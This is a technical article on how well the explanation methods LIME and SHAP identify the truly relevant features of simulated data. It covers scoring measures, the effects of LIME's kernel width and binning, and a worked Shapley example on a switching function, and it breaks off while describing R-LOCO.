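# How well LIME and SHAP recover the true signal features of simulated data

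## The question, the two methods in outline, and a running example

A machine-learning model that predicts a house price or a patient's risk usually gives no reasons for its prediction. Local explanation methods try to explain one prediction at a time. A local explanation is a list of scores, one for each feature (a column of the input table, such as age or floor area), and a large score means that the feature mattered a lot in that prediction. LIME and SHAP are the two best-known methods of this kind. In their general form, both work without looking inside the model. They change the input, or hide parts of it, and record how the output changes.

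Whether the high scores go to the right features is a separate question, and it is very hard to answer with real data because a hospital table, for example, doesn't come with a list of the columns that produce the outcome. Liang, Rewolinski and colleagues (2025), in *Local MDI+*, give this as their reason for testing first on simulated outcomes, where the experimenter writes the rule and so knows the answer. Deleting a feature from real data and watching the prediction doesn't settle the question. The deleted value needs a substitute, and Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, point out that the substitute can create an input unlike anything in the data. Even a clean deletion would only show what the model does with the feature, not whether the feature has anything to do with the outcome in the world.

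### From data to explanation

A simulated test starts with a data-generating process, the known rule and noise that produce the inputs and outcomes. Features used to compute the outcome are signal features, and all others are noise features. Liang and colleagues, for example, take their input columns from real tables to keep realistic correlations, and pick some at random as signal features. They then compute the outcome using formulas, the simplest of which is a sum of five features. In the regression tests they also add noise, enough in the hardest setting that the formula accounts for only 10% of the variation in the outcome.

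The experimenter draws a sample from this data-generating process (300 to 1,000 rows here) and trains a predictor on it. The trained predictor is the fitted model, in this case a random forest, which averages the outputs of 100 decision trees. LIME or SHAP then takes one row, creates altered versions of it (perturbed inputs), gets the fitted model's prediction for each, and uses these predictions to compute feature scores.

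A signal feature can be lost at any stage between the simulated data and the final scores. Noise, or an accidental pattern in a small sample, can obscure the feature so that the model never learns to use it. Even if the model does learn it, the perturbed inputs may fall in a region where the model had no training data, or reducing the model's behavior to one number per feature may obscure the feature's role. Only errors that arise after the model is fitted can be attributed to LIME and SHAP. But comparing the final scores with the rule that generated the data doesn't show at which stage a disagreement arose.

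Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, call this difficulty the "blame problem". They object that earlier benchmarks derive "correct" scores from simulated data, which may not match an imperfect model trained on those data. They instead build small neural networks by hand, so that each network computes its rule without error. Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, keeps trained models but also runs the tests on the true function. Oh's measure looks for interactions, meaning features whose effects depend on one another. On the true functions it recovered them exactly, with no false ones. On fitted models, the proportion of top-ranked pairs that were correct fell to between 0.86 and 0.91. The measure was the same in both runs, so most of that loss presumably came from the fitting.

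### Three things an explanation can be right about

The phrase "the true features" is ambiguous. A study can score an explanation against the signal features of the data-generating process, the features that the fitted model uses for at least one input, or only the locally active features, which are those that have an effect at the point being explained. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues explicitly distinguish the data from the model and choose the model as the standard. In their view, a faithful explanation should report a spurious correlation if the model relies on one.

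A simulation by Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, shows how a model can rely on features that had no part in generating the outcome. They started from a medical table with 79 features for 14,407 people and simulated a yes-or-no outcome that depended only on age and body mass index. They then made the effect of body mass index more curved in each successive version, and trained a linear model and a set of boosted decision trees on each. As the curve became more pronounced, the linear model put more weight on the irrelevant features, presumably because they helped it approximate a curve that it could not represent.

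Suppose an explanation of one of the linear model's predictions gives a high score to one of those irrelevant columns. The explanation is correct about the model, which does use the column, but wrong about the data. An explanation that named only age and body mass index would be right about the data but wrong about the model, and it would get full marks in a study that scores explanations against the data-generating process. Test accuracy does not reliably show whether a model uses irrelevant columns. Lundberg and colleagues argue that the trees remain preferable even where the linear model predicts equally well, because the linear model's connection to the data is harder to trust.

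A suppressor variable can cause the same problem even when the model fits well. This is a feature that is unrelated to the outcome on its own but helps prediction by cancelling noise in another feature. A very good model will use it, so a faithful explanation will assign it importance.

### LIME and SHAP in outline

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). The idea is that a simple model may approximate a complicated one near a single input. LIME creates many altered copies of the input being explained; for a text, it deletes random words. It records the fitted model's output for each copy and gives closer copies more weight. A setting called the kernel width controls how fast the weights fall with distance from the original. LIME then fits a simple surrogate model to the weighted outputs. The surrogate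 is usually a linear model with few features, and its coefficients are the explanation.

The first test of LIME checked whether it could find the locally active features. Ribeiro and colleagues trained sparse logistic regressions and decision trees on product reviews, restricting both to at most ten words for any one review. Because these models are readable, they could see which words each prediction used without simulating any data. LIME recovered more than 90% of those words. The test did not check whether the words really carried the reviewer's opinion. Its measure was recall, which penalises only missed words, so if a prediction used four words, an explanation of ten could include all four plus six that the model ignored and still score perfectly.

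*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. SHAP starts from the model's average prediction, then reveals the input's values one at a time and credits each feature with the resulting change in the expected prediction. The features revealed so far form a coalition, and SHAP averages out the rest, usually with values drawn from a sample called the background data. A feature's credit can depend on which features were revealed before it, so SHAP averages the credit over all possible orders. The resulting scores add up exactly to the difference between the average prediction and the prediction for this input.

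Marginal Shapley values fill in the absent features without using the values of the features already in the coalition. Conditional Shapley values take those values into account, so that a tall person is not given a toddler's weight. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that neither version is better in general and that the choice depends on the application. The two versions are the same when the features are independent.

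The number of coalitions doubles with every added feature, so exact computation soon becomes impractical for an arbitrary model. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP samples coalitions and estimates the scores by a weighted regression, which works with any model but leaves some random error. TreeSHAP, which Lundberg and colleagues built for decision trees and their ensembles, computes the values directly from the structure of the trees. Because it doesn't sample coalitions, repeated runs on the same model give the same answer. The values are exact only for the fitted trees, so if the trees have learned a noise feature, TreeSHAP will attribute part of the prediction to it. SHAP is a family of methods. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) compares 24 algorithms, which differ in how they remove a feature's information and how they keep the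 computation manageable.

### The running example

One small rule is enough to show much of what follows. Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, use six independent features, each spread evenly over the interval from −1 to 1, and the function

f(X) = X1 + X2 if X6 ≤ 0, and f(X) = X3 + X4 if X6 > 0.

The function f adds up the first pair of features when X6 is on one side of zero and the second pair when it is on the other. It never uses X5, so X5 is the only noise feature, and the signal features are X1, X2, X3, X4 and X6. Amoukou and Brunel apply LIME and SHAP to f itself instead of a trained model, and they add no noise to the outcome. The model therefore uses the same features as the data-generating process. If the scores are off, the cause is either the explainer or a mistaken expectation of what it should show.

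At the point x = (0.2, 0.9, 0.8, 0, 0, −0.5), X6 is negative, so the function adds only X1 and X2, giving f(x) = 0.2 + 0.9 = 1.1. The point is deliberately awkward because X1 is active but has a small value, while X3 has a large value that the function ignores here. Changing X3 to any value between −1 and 1 would leave the output at 1.1. Ranking X3 high is therefore defensible as an explanation of the whole rule but mistaken as an explanation of this prediction. The average of f over all inputs is zero, so the SHAP scores at x must add up to 1.1, and it matters a good deal which features receive a share of that total.

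Whether X6 matters at x depends on how far it is moved. Moving it from −0.5 to −0.1 changes nothing, but moving it past zero switches the rule, and the output drops from 1.1 to 0.8 + 0 = 0.8. Amoukou and Brunel leave X6 out of their scoring, reasoning that a variable that defines the regions can be considered globally important. So in the running example "locally active" means X1 and X2, and X6 is named separately where its role as selector matters.

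### How studies score the answers

Most studies use the size of a feature's score and ignore its sign. The most common measure is the share of true features among the k highest-scoring features, where k is the number of true features. Suppose an explanation of f(x) gives X2 a score of 0.4, X3 0.3, X1 0.2, X4 0.1 and X5 zero, leaving X6 aside. If the true features are X1 and X2, the top two are X2 and X3, so the explanation has found half of the true features.

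AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) uses the whole ranking. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen signal feature has a higher score than a randomly chosen noise feature, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. It can be calculated the same way for active and inactive features. Here X2 scores higher than all three inactive features, and X1 scores higher than X4 and X5 but lower than X3. The active feature therefore scores higher in five of six comparisons, which gives an AUROC of 0.83. Liang and colleagues compute AUROC separately for every explained row. To study correlation, they compare the average ranks of signal features, noise features correlated with the signal, and independent noise features. This shows which kind of noise feature ranks near the top.

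The same invented explanation looks quite different when the target changes:

| Measure | True features: signal features X1 to X4 | True features: locally active X1 and X2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share found in the top k | 4 of 4 | 1 of 2 |
| AUROC | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Average rank of the true features (best possible) | 2.5 (2.5) | 2.0 (1.5) |

The scores are the same in both columns, but a study would find that the explainer performed perfectly against the first target and missed half of the relevant features against the second.

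Some studies also compare amounts by measuring the distance between the vector of scores and a reference vector. Lee and colleagues use the mean squared error for most of their tests on tabular data. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical, and an overlap measure, which adds up the smaller of the two values for each feature and reaches 1 when the scores and reference are identical. If the reference at x is what each feature adds to the sum, 0.2 and 0.9, then rescaling gives 0.18 for X1 and 0.82 for X2, and the overlap with the invented explanation is 0.18 + 0.40 = 0.58. To use these measures, someone has to decide how much credit each feature deserves, as well as which features are true. A reference based on the effect of one small, equal step in each feature would instead give X1 and X2 the same weight.

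## How LIME fits a local line and which features it misreports

LIME's scores depend on which altered inputs it draws, how it codes them for the surrogate model and how much weight each one gets. The open-source lime package has default settings for all three, which Amoukou and Brunel, for example, kept in their main comparison of explainers. The settings described here come from the official LIME documentation and a public copy of the package's source file for tables, *lime tabular*.

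### The procedure and its defaults

The package uses 5,000 samples, the first of which is the row being explained. It splits each numerical feature into four bins at the quartiles of the training data. For each of the other 4,999 samples, it picks one bin per feature at random and draws a value within that bin from a truncated normal distribution. The fitted model makes its predictions from these drawn values.

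The surrogate receives only a 1 or a 0 for each feature. The value is 1 if the sample falls in the same bin as the explained row, and 0 if it falls in any of the other three. If floor area has a coefficient of 20,000 in the explanation of a house price, the predicted price is about 20,000 higher, on weighted average, when floor area is in this house's bin than when it is in one of the other three. The coefficient compares bins, so it doesn't give the slope of price against floor area.

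If users turn binning off, LIME draws each feature from a normal distribution with that feature's mean and standard deviation in the training data, and fits the surrogate on standardised values. These samples are centred on the average of the training data, which may be some distance from the explained row. The `sample_around_instance` option centres them on the explained row instead, but it has an effect only when binning is off. With or without binning, LIME draws features independently, so it can produce unrealistic rows when the real features are correlated.

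LIME then gives each sample the weight exp(−d² / 2h²), where d is its distance from the explained row and h is the kernel width. The default width is 0.75 times the square root of the number of features. With binning on, d² is the number of features whose bins don't match. At the default width, a sample that mismatches on every feature gets a weight of exp(−1/1.125), or 0.41, regardless of the number of features. The default explanation is therefore not very local, because even the most distant possible sample counts 41% as much as a perfect match.

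LIME then chooses the coefficients b that minimise

Σᵢ wᵢ [f(xᵢ) − b₀ − Σⱼ bⱼzᵢⱼ]² + λ Σⱼ bⱼ²

Here f(xᵢ) is the fitted model's output for sample i, wᵢ is the sample's weight, and zᵢⱼ is the coded value of feature j (0 or 1 with binning, a standardised number without binning). The first part penalises a poor fit, most heavily for close samples. The second part is the ridge penalty, which pulls all coefficients towards zero.

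The package also selects which features to report, with a default maximum of ten. If the maximum is six or fewer, it adds features one at a time. If the maximum is higher, it first fits all the features, then keeps those with the largest product of coefficient and value at the explained row. With binning on, that value is 1 for every feature, so the package keeps the features with the largest coefficients. With binning off, a feature at exactly its average has a standardised value of zero, so its product is zero whatever its coefficient. If the table has more features than the explanation can include, the package drops such a feature first, even if the model relies on it heavily.

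### What happens when the model is already linear

LIME recovers the slopes of a linear model exactly when it uses no bins or ridge penalty, because a weighted regression on the outputs of a linear function returns that function's slopes, whatever the weights are. Binning introduces an error, and Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) calculated its size in *Explaining the Explainer*.

They assumed normally distributed features with equal spread and left out the ridge penalty. They also measured distance between the actual values instead of counting mismatched bins. For a model with slopes aⱼ, they proved that the coefficients settle, as the number of samples grows, at

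βⱼ = −aⱼθⱼ / [αⱼ(1 − αⱼ)]

In this formula, αⱼ is the weighted share of samples that fall in the explained row's bin for feature j. The weighted samples follow a bell curve, and θⱼ is proportional to the curve's height at the upper edge of the bin minus its height at the lower edge. The formula can be rearranged to show that βⱼ equals the slope times the difference between the feature's weighted average inside the bin and its weighted average outside.

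A feature with zero slope therefore gets a coefficient of zero. Garreau and von Luxburg checked this on f(x) = 10x₁ − 10x₂, adding eight features that the function ignores. They used 20 runs of 10,000 samples each at a width of 1. The coefficients of the eight ignored features were zero apart from sampling noise. These explanations would get a perfect AUROC for separating signal features from noise features.

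The sizes were much less accurate. The two slopes are equal in magnitude, but the theoretical coefficients are 11.4 and −4.1. The paper describes LIME's coefficients as proportional to the model's partial derivatives (its slopes at the explained point). This is easy to misread, because the constant of proportionality differs for each feature and depends on where the explained value lies within its bin. A feature with a gentle slope can therefore outrank one with a steep slope.

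The problem gets worse at other kernel widths. When Garreau and von Luxburg changed the width from 1 to 0.53, the coefficient of x₂ vanished while that of x₁ did not, although the model still depended on x₂ exactly as much as before. A narrow kernel centres the weighted samples on the explained value, and a wider one moves the centre towards the average of the data. If the centre is exactly in the middle of the bin at some width, the averages inside and outside the bin are equal and the coefficient is zero. At narrower widths, the coefficient has the wrong sign.

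This can happen only when the middle of the bin lies between the data average and the explained value, so the value must be in the outer half of one of the two inner bins. For a normally distributed feature cut at its quartiles, about 24% of values are in that range. For such a feature, the width at which the coefficient vanishes is never more than one standard deviation.

Package users may not need to worry about this failure. The package's distance only counts mismatched bins, so it gives every value within a bin the same weight and weights the other three bins equally. For a linear model, neither average in the contrast then depends on the width, so without the ridge penalty, changing the width cannot make the coefficient vanish. Garreau and von Luxburg do expect the same behavior from the package, because they regard their distance as a smoothed version of the package's. (They also give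 the default width as 0.75 times the number of features, while the documented default uses the square root of that number.) The size of a coefficient in the package still depends on the bin. If a bin's average equals the average of the other bins, which can happen with a skewed feature, the coefficient is zero at every width.

Most models that people want explained are not linear. Garreau and von Luxburg also trained a kernel regression, which can fit curves, on Boston house prices with 13 features. At a width of 1, LIME's coefficients roughly matched the formula when the model's local slopes replaced aⱼ. The authors don't expect this to hold at large widths, because the samples then cover regions where the slopes differ.

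### The running example at different widths

The switching function from the previous section has this kind of change in slope, because X3 and X4 replace X1 and X2 in the sum once X6 rises above zero. At the explained point, X6 is −0.5. The figures below are calculated directly from the package's formulas, not taken from a published experiment. The first ones leave out binning, the ridge penalty and sampling error.

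The samples have independent features and the kernel treats each feature separately, so the features remain independent after weighting. The coefficient of X1 is therefore the weighted average of its slope over the samples. This slope is 1 where X6 is negative and 0 where X6 is positive, so the coefficient is the weighted share of samples with a negative X6. Similarly, the coefficients of X3 and X4 are each the weighted share of samples with a positive X6. An inactive feature gets a coefficient of zero only if every sample with nonzero weight has X6 on the same side of zero as the point being explained.

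With six features, LIME's default width h is 0.75 × √6, or 1.84. A feature spread evenly from −1 to 1 has a standard deviation of 0.577, so X6 = −0.5 is 0.866 standard deviations below the average. In standardised units, the weighted values of X6 follow a normal distribution with mean −0.866 / (1 + h²) and variance h² / (1 + h²). At the default width, the mean is only −0.20 and the standard deviation is 0.88, so 41% of the weight lies above zero.

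| Kernel width | X1 and X2 (active) | X3 and X4 (inactive) | Effective samples out of 5,000, at the data centre | Effective samples, at the explained point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.84 (default) | 0.59 | 0.41 | about 4,300 | about 3,400 |
| 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.27 | about 2,100 | about 880 |
| 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.06 | about 230 | about 36 |
| 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.0004 | about 7 | below 1 |

The coefficients in the table are per unit of X. The package reports them per standard deviation, which multiplies each one by 0.577 and leaves the order unchanged.

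At the default width, LIME ranks the two active features first. It also gives X3 and X4, which have no effect at this point, about 70% of the active features' score, so most readers would conclude that all four matter. Moving the point as far from the switch as the data go, with X6 at −1, helps little, and X3 and X4 still get 0.33. The selector X6 has a coefficient of only about −0.05, because crossing the switch replaces one sum with another that has a similar average.

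The package returns the surrogate's R², the share of the variation in the weighted outputs that the line accounts for, which would be about 0.52 here. A value this low is a warning that a straight line fits poorly, but the user can't tell from it which of the four coefficients to distrust.

Adding features that the function never uses increases the coefficients LIME gives to inactive features, because the default kernel width grows with the number of columns. With 14 more noise features, the width is 3.35 and the inactive coefficients rise to 0.47, even though the function and the explained values of X1 to X6 are unchanged.

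Narrowing the kernel to a width of 0.25 makes the inactive coefficients practically zero, but it leaves hardly any samples close enough to count. The last two columns of the table give the effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted samples that would carry the same information. At a width of 0.25, 5,000 samples have an effective size of about seven, even at the centre of the data, where samples are densest. The regression has seven unknowns (six slopes and an intercept). Each additional feature, even one that the model ignores, cuts the effective sample size to about a third.

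At the width that gives the right answer in theory, the calculated effective sample size is less than one at the explained point, which is far from the centre. A real sample can't count as less than one observation, so this means the fit depends on whichever draw lands nearest. The explained row always has weight 1, and the other 4,999 samples have a combined expected weight of about 0.09, compared with about 1,260 at the default width. The ridge penalty does not shrink with the weights, so when LIME runs, the penalty would push nearly all the coefficients to zero.

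### What binning does to the same example

The analysis so far had binning off, but LIME turns it on by default. With quartile bins, each feature in the running example has bin edges at −0.5, 0 and 0.5. Each coefficient is then a contrast between bins, multiplied by the weighted share of samples in which the feature is active.

The bins remove most of the remaining locality. At the default width, a mismatch on X6 lowers a sample's weight by only 14%, and 48% of the total weight is on the wrong side of the switch. The contrasts also differ a lot between features with equal slopes. X2 = 0.9 is in the top bin, where X2 averages 0.75, compared with −0.25 across the other three bins, so its contrast is 1. X1 = 0.2 is in an inner bin, and its contrast is only 0.33.

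| Feature | Value at the explained point | Coefficient without bins | Coefficient with quartile bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 (active) | 0.2 | 0.59 | 0.17 |
| X2 (active) | 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| X3 (inactive) | 0.8 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| X4 (inactive) | 0 | 0.41 | 0.16 in size, either sign |
| X5 (noise) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X6 (selector) | −0.5 | −0.05 | 0.01 or less |

Turning on the default binning is enough to move the inactive X3 up to second place, well ahead of the active X1. Leaving X6 aside, the top two then contain only one of the two active features, and the AUROC for separating active from inactive features drops from 1 to 0.83. X4 lies exactly on the boundary between two bins, so its sign depends on whether the training sample's median falls just above or just below zero.

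X5 gets zero in both versions. LIME separates signal features from noise features quite well here, except that it nearly misses the selector. However, it fails to identify which signal features are active at this point. Amoukou and Brunel's experiments with switching functions also show that LIME does poorly at identifying locally active features.

### Changing the width on real data

Amoukou and Brunel tested how much the width matters for a model trained on real data. They trained a random forest on 80% of the German credit dataset, which has 1,000 rows and 20 features, and used LIME to explain its predictions for the remaining rows at two widths. The first was the median distance between pairs of rows, a common rule of thumb for kernels but not the package default, and the second was half of that. Between the two widths, 20% of the LIME coefficients changed sign.

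A changed sign is serious for a loan applicant, who would learn from one explanation that a feature counted in their favour and from the other that it counted against them. Both explanations may still be right about the forest, because the two widths describe neighbourhoods of different sizes, and a model's average slope can be positive in the small one and negative in the large one. Some of the flips may also be sampling noise, since a coefficient near zero can change sign between two runs with the same width. The test still shows that changing the width can reverse LIME's signs, so a report of the signs is incomplete without the width. Garreau and von Luxburg found no principled way to choose the width.

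### Unstable explanations and the proposed remedies

Even with the settings fixed, LIME can give different explanations for the same prediction because it draws new samples each time. Amoukou and Brunel cite Zhang and colleagues (2019), Zafar and Khan (2019) and Visani and colleagues (2020), who all found this in repeated runs. They also cite Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) for a different kind of instability, in which two nearly identical inputs get very different coefficients. LIME now has many variants, and some, such as *GLIME* (2023), explicitly aim to improve stability, but a stable explanation can still be wrong.

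The easiest remedy is to fix the random seed, which the package allows, so that every run returns the same coefficients. Their error is as large as before, but the user can no longer see it by running LIME again.

In Garreau and von Luxburg's theorem, the error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so quadrupling the samples halves it. In the running example without bins, 5,000 samples at the default width leave an error of roughly 0.02 in each coefficient, too small to close the gap of 0.18 between active and inactive features. If X6 were −0.05 instead of −0.5, the gap would be only about 0.02, and X3 could outrank X1 in one run and not in the next. More samples would eventually settle the order, but the coefficients would settle at 0.51 and 0.49. More samples can't bring the inactive features' coefficients to zero, because the kernel determines the weighted share of samples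 beyond the switch. Garreau and von Luxburg likewise found that the surrogate's prediction at the explained point missed the model's output by an amount that did not average out over 100 runs.

The package also offers Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each feature's range into equal slices and takes one value from each. This spreads the samples more evenly and can make the result less noisy for the same number of model calls. It doesn't change the kernel or the surrogate, so any errors they cause remain.

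Tuning the kernel width with a good criterion could correct that sort of mistake. Agreement between repeated runs is a poor criterion on its own, since wide kernels use more of the samples and so tend to give more consistent results. In the running example, it would select the default width rather than 0.25 and keep the inactive coefficients at 0.41. Also requiring a high R² would reduce the width but make the coefficients noisier. A width of about 0.5 looks like a reasonable compromise at the centre of the data, but it leaves only about 36 effective samples at the explained point.

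Centring the samples on the explained row makes that compromise easier. With binning off and `sample_around_instance` on, the inactive coefficients at the default width fall from 0.41 to 0.16. At a width of 0.5 they fall to 0.03, and the effective sample size is about 230 instead of 36. This seems to me the most useful of the simple changes, but it has a drawback when the explained row is near the edge of the data. X2 is 0.9 in this row and never exceeds 1 in the data, but 43% of the centred samples would have an X2 above 1. The switching function is defined there, but a fitted model would have to extrapolate, and LIME would be explaining the extrapolation.

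None of these remedies addresses the jumps that bins cause between neighbouring inputs. If X1 in the running example moves from 0.49 to 0.51, it crosses into the top bin and its coefficient under the default settings rises from 0.17 to 0.52, although the function's slope is 1 on both sides. Turning binning off removes this jump. Other variants change the surrogate. BMB-LIME, one of many variants listed in the survey *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), models local nonlinearity and uncertainty. A curved surrogate could in principle follow a bend that a line averages away, but it would need enough nearby samples to locate the bend.

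In *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations for Neural Ranking Models*, Akhavan Rahnama, Galera Alfaro and colleagues directly compared sampling schemes. They trained a model to rank search results using 100 features from a Yahoo dataset. The model adds up the outputs of separate small networks, one for each feature, so they could read off each feature's contribution and use it as the correct answer. This tests whether LIME describes the model, not the data.

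They explained the results that the model ranked second and tenth for 20 queries. Their four versions of LIME used Gaussian noise around the explained row, Latin hypercube sampling, interpolation between nearby points, and DLIME, which was designed to be deterministic. DLIME groups candidate samples by similarity and keeps the group nearest the explained row. Here the candidates came from Latin hypercube sampling, which is random, so a repeated run would still need a fixed seed to give the same answer.

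The LIME versions with Gaussian, Latin hypercube and DLIME sampling matched the model's own contributions best in most cases, ahead of the official LIME package and Kernel SHAP. None of the LIME-based methods was faithful in every case. Results varied with the number of samples and with whether the explained item ranked second or tenth. At some sample sizes, two older methods for explaining ranking models did best on the second-placed items. It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the sampling, because Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues also dropped the feature-selection step and replaced the model's numerical output with a yes-or-no label for whether a sample would rank near the top.

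## How SHAP averages over feature subsets and credits inactive features

LIME credits X3 in the running example because many of its samples lie beyond the switch, and a narrower kernel reduces that credit. SHAP has no kernel width to adjust, and it ranks the inactive X3 above the active X1. Sampling error does not cause this ranking, because SHAP's scores for this function are simple enough to compute exactly by hand.

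### The Shapley formula and its axioms

Write v(S) for the model's average output when only the features in coalition S are revealed. The Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here M is the number of features, |S| is the size of the coalition, and the sum runs over all coalitions that leave out i. The first bracket is the share of the M! orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. The second is the change in the average output from adding i to S. The formula therefore equals the average over orders described in the first section, which is the form *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) uses.

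This is the only formula that satisfies all four of the following axioms. Efficiency means the scores add up to f(x) minus the average output. Symmetry means two features get equal scores if adding either one to any coalition that contains neither changes its value by the same amount. The dummy axiom means a feature gets a score of zero if adding it never changes a coalition's value. Linearity means a feature's score for the sum of two models is the sum of its scores for each model.

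Lundberg and Lee derive the same formula from a slightly different set of properties. They keep efficiency but call it "local accuracy". Consistency requires that a feature's score not fall when the model changes so that the feature's contribution rises or stays the same in every coalition. Missingness, the remaining property, requires that features absent from the input get no credit.

The axioms determine how to divide the total once v is fixed, but none of them is stated in terms of which features are active at the explained point x. The dummy axiom comes closest, but it covers only features that make no difference in any coalition, and a feature that is inactive at x can still make a difference when another feature is hidden.

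### Kernel SHAP as a regression

Lundberg and Lee proved that Kernel SHAP's weighted regression, which closely resembles LIME's, gives the formula's exact scores if it uses every coalition. Each coalition becomes a row with a 1 for every feature in it and a 0 for every other feature, and the response is the coalition's value. A coalition of k features gets the weight

(M − 1) / [ C(M, k) × k × (M − k) ]

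where C(M, k) is the number of coalitions of that size. There is no ridge penalty. The weight is infinite for the empty and full coalitions, which forces the surrogate to return the average output when every feature is hidden and f(x) when none is.

Six features form only 62 coalitions besides the empty and full sets, so Kernel SHAP can use them all. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* tested Kernel SHAP's regression when coalitions have to be sampled, comparing it with averaging over a sample of feature orders. The regression estimates were much more accurate on both a dense decision tree over 10 features and a sparse one that used 3 of 100.

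The weights also show why SHAP isn't local in the way that LIME tries to be. With six features, a coalition of one or five features has a weight of 1/6, compared with 1/24 for two or four and 1/36 for three. A coalition that keeps only one feature therefore counts as much as one that hides only one. If the coalition keeps only X3 = 0.8, the other five values come from random background rows, half of which have X6 above zero. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) classes Kernel SHAP as a local approximation of the model, but Kernel SHAP's neighbourhood is defined by which features are switched on or off, not by how close the values are to x.

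### The running example by hand

The explained point is again x = (0.2, 0.9, 0.8, 0, 0, −0.5), where the function adds X1 and X2. Hidden features average zero. If a coalition contains X6, the function always uses this first rule, so the coalition's value is the sum of whichever of X1 and X2 it contains. If the coalition leaves out X6, each rule applies to half of the background rows, so the value is half the sum of whichever of X1 and X2 it contains, plus half the sum of whichever of X3 and X4 it contains.

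| Feature | Change in average output if X6 is already revealed | Change if X6 is still hidden | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 (active) | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| X2 (active) | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.675 |
| X3 (inactive) | 0 | 0.4 | 0.20 |
| X4 (inactive) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X5 (noise) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X6 (selector) | – | – | 0.075 |

X6 comes before any other given feature in half of all orders, so the score of each of the first five features is the average of the two middle columns. Active features get three quarters of their value and inactive ones get a quarter. X4 is inactive and gets no credit only because its value is zero. X6 scores a quarter of (X1 + X2 − X3 − X4), or 0.075, and the six scores add up to 1.1, as efficiency requires.

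SHAP's top two features are X2 and X3, as in the invented explanation in the first section, so it recovers one of the two active features. Its AUROC for separating active from inactive features is 0.83.

All of X3's credit comes from coalitions that leave out X6. While X6 is hidden, learning that X3 is 0.8 raises the expected output by 0.4. Revealing X6 removes that 0.4, but the formula attributes the loss to X6 and leaves X3's credit unchanged. The score of X6 therefore combines 0.275 from the active pair with −0.2 from the inactive pair. The −0.2 offsets X3's 0.20 in the total, but a reader can't tell this from the six scores.

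Amoukou and Brunel warn more generally that positive and negative contributions can cancel and leave an influential feature with a score near zero. For example, suppose f(X) = X1(1 − 2X2), with both features again spread evenly from −1 to 1. At X1 = 0.8 and X2 = 1, the output is −0.8. Revealing X1 first raises the expected output from 0 to 0.8, while revealing it after X2 lowers the output from 0 to −0.8. These two changes average to zero, so X2 receives the entire −0.8, even though any change in X1 at this point moves the output by the same amount in the opposite direction. Amoukou and Brunel note that global Shapley values based on explained variance avoid this problem because revealing a feature never lowers the explained variance.

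### What the theorem proves

Amoukou and Brunel generalised the running example to any piecewise linear function whose regions are boxes, each defined by one interval per feature. They assumed independent features and exact computation. Because SHAP scores are linear in the function being explained, they could split the function into one piece per region and add up the pieces' scores.

Their formula becomes quite short for a feature j that isn't part of any region's boundary:

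φⱼ = (xⱼ − average of Xⱼ) × Σₖ aⱼₖ qₖ

Here aⱼₖ is the feature's slope in region k. The weight qₖ is the chance of landing in region k when SHAP keeps a coalition's features at their observed values and redraws the rest, averaged over coalitions with the Shapley weights. In the running example, q is 3/4 for the region that contains x and 1/4 for the other. A feature gets no credit from regions that don't contain x only if its slopes there are zero or cancel out, if its observed value equals its average, or if the redrawn points can't land in those regions for any coalition.

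Exact Shapley values therefore don't isolate the locally active features, even with independent features and no estimation error. But Amoukou and Brunel argue more broadly in their abstract that a sound method should give no credit to features that neither influence the output nor depend statistically on features that do, such as those with a zero coefficient in a linear model. They say that both SHAP and LIME violate this requirement.

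That claim is too strong for exact SHAP. If a function never uses a feature, the feature has a slope of zero in every region and helps to draw none of the region boundaries, so Amoukou and Brunel's own formula gives it exactly zero, as the dummy axiom requires. X5 is an example. The broad wording seems to come from their definition, which counts a feature as "important globally" only if it helps to draw the region boundaries. By that definition X3 is globally irrelevant, although the function uses it for half of all inputs. SHAP's failure concerns features that are inactive for the input being explained but active for other inputs.

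Their evidence on LIME needs a similar correction. They applied LIME to the switching function with slopes of 0 for X1, 2 for X2, 0 for X3 and 5 for X4, and found non-zero coefficients for both X1 and X3. With these slopes the function never uses either feature. LIME's coefficients for unused features approach zero as the number of samples grows, as they did for X5 in the previous section, so the non-zero coefficients were probably sampling noise.

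### How R-LOCO works

Amoukou and Brunel propose a replacement, R-LOCO (Regional Leave Out COvariates). It builds on LOCO, a global measure that compares the error of a model trained on all the features with that of a model trained without one of them. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, express a feature's LOCO importance as the drop in regression R² when the feature is left out, multiplied by the variance of the outcome. They also show that a global Shapley value is a weighted average of LOCO values over smaller models. In their view, LOCO's main drawback is that a feature's importance also depends on its correlation with the other features.

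R-LOCO trains one model with all the features and, for each feature, another model without it. For every row, it lists how much the error rises when each feature is missing. It then clusters the rows by these lists, not by their input values, and averages the lists within each cluster. This average is the explanation for every row in the cluster. A new row joins the cluster whose members are nearest to it in the input space.

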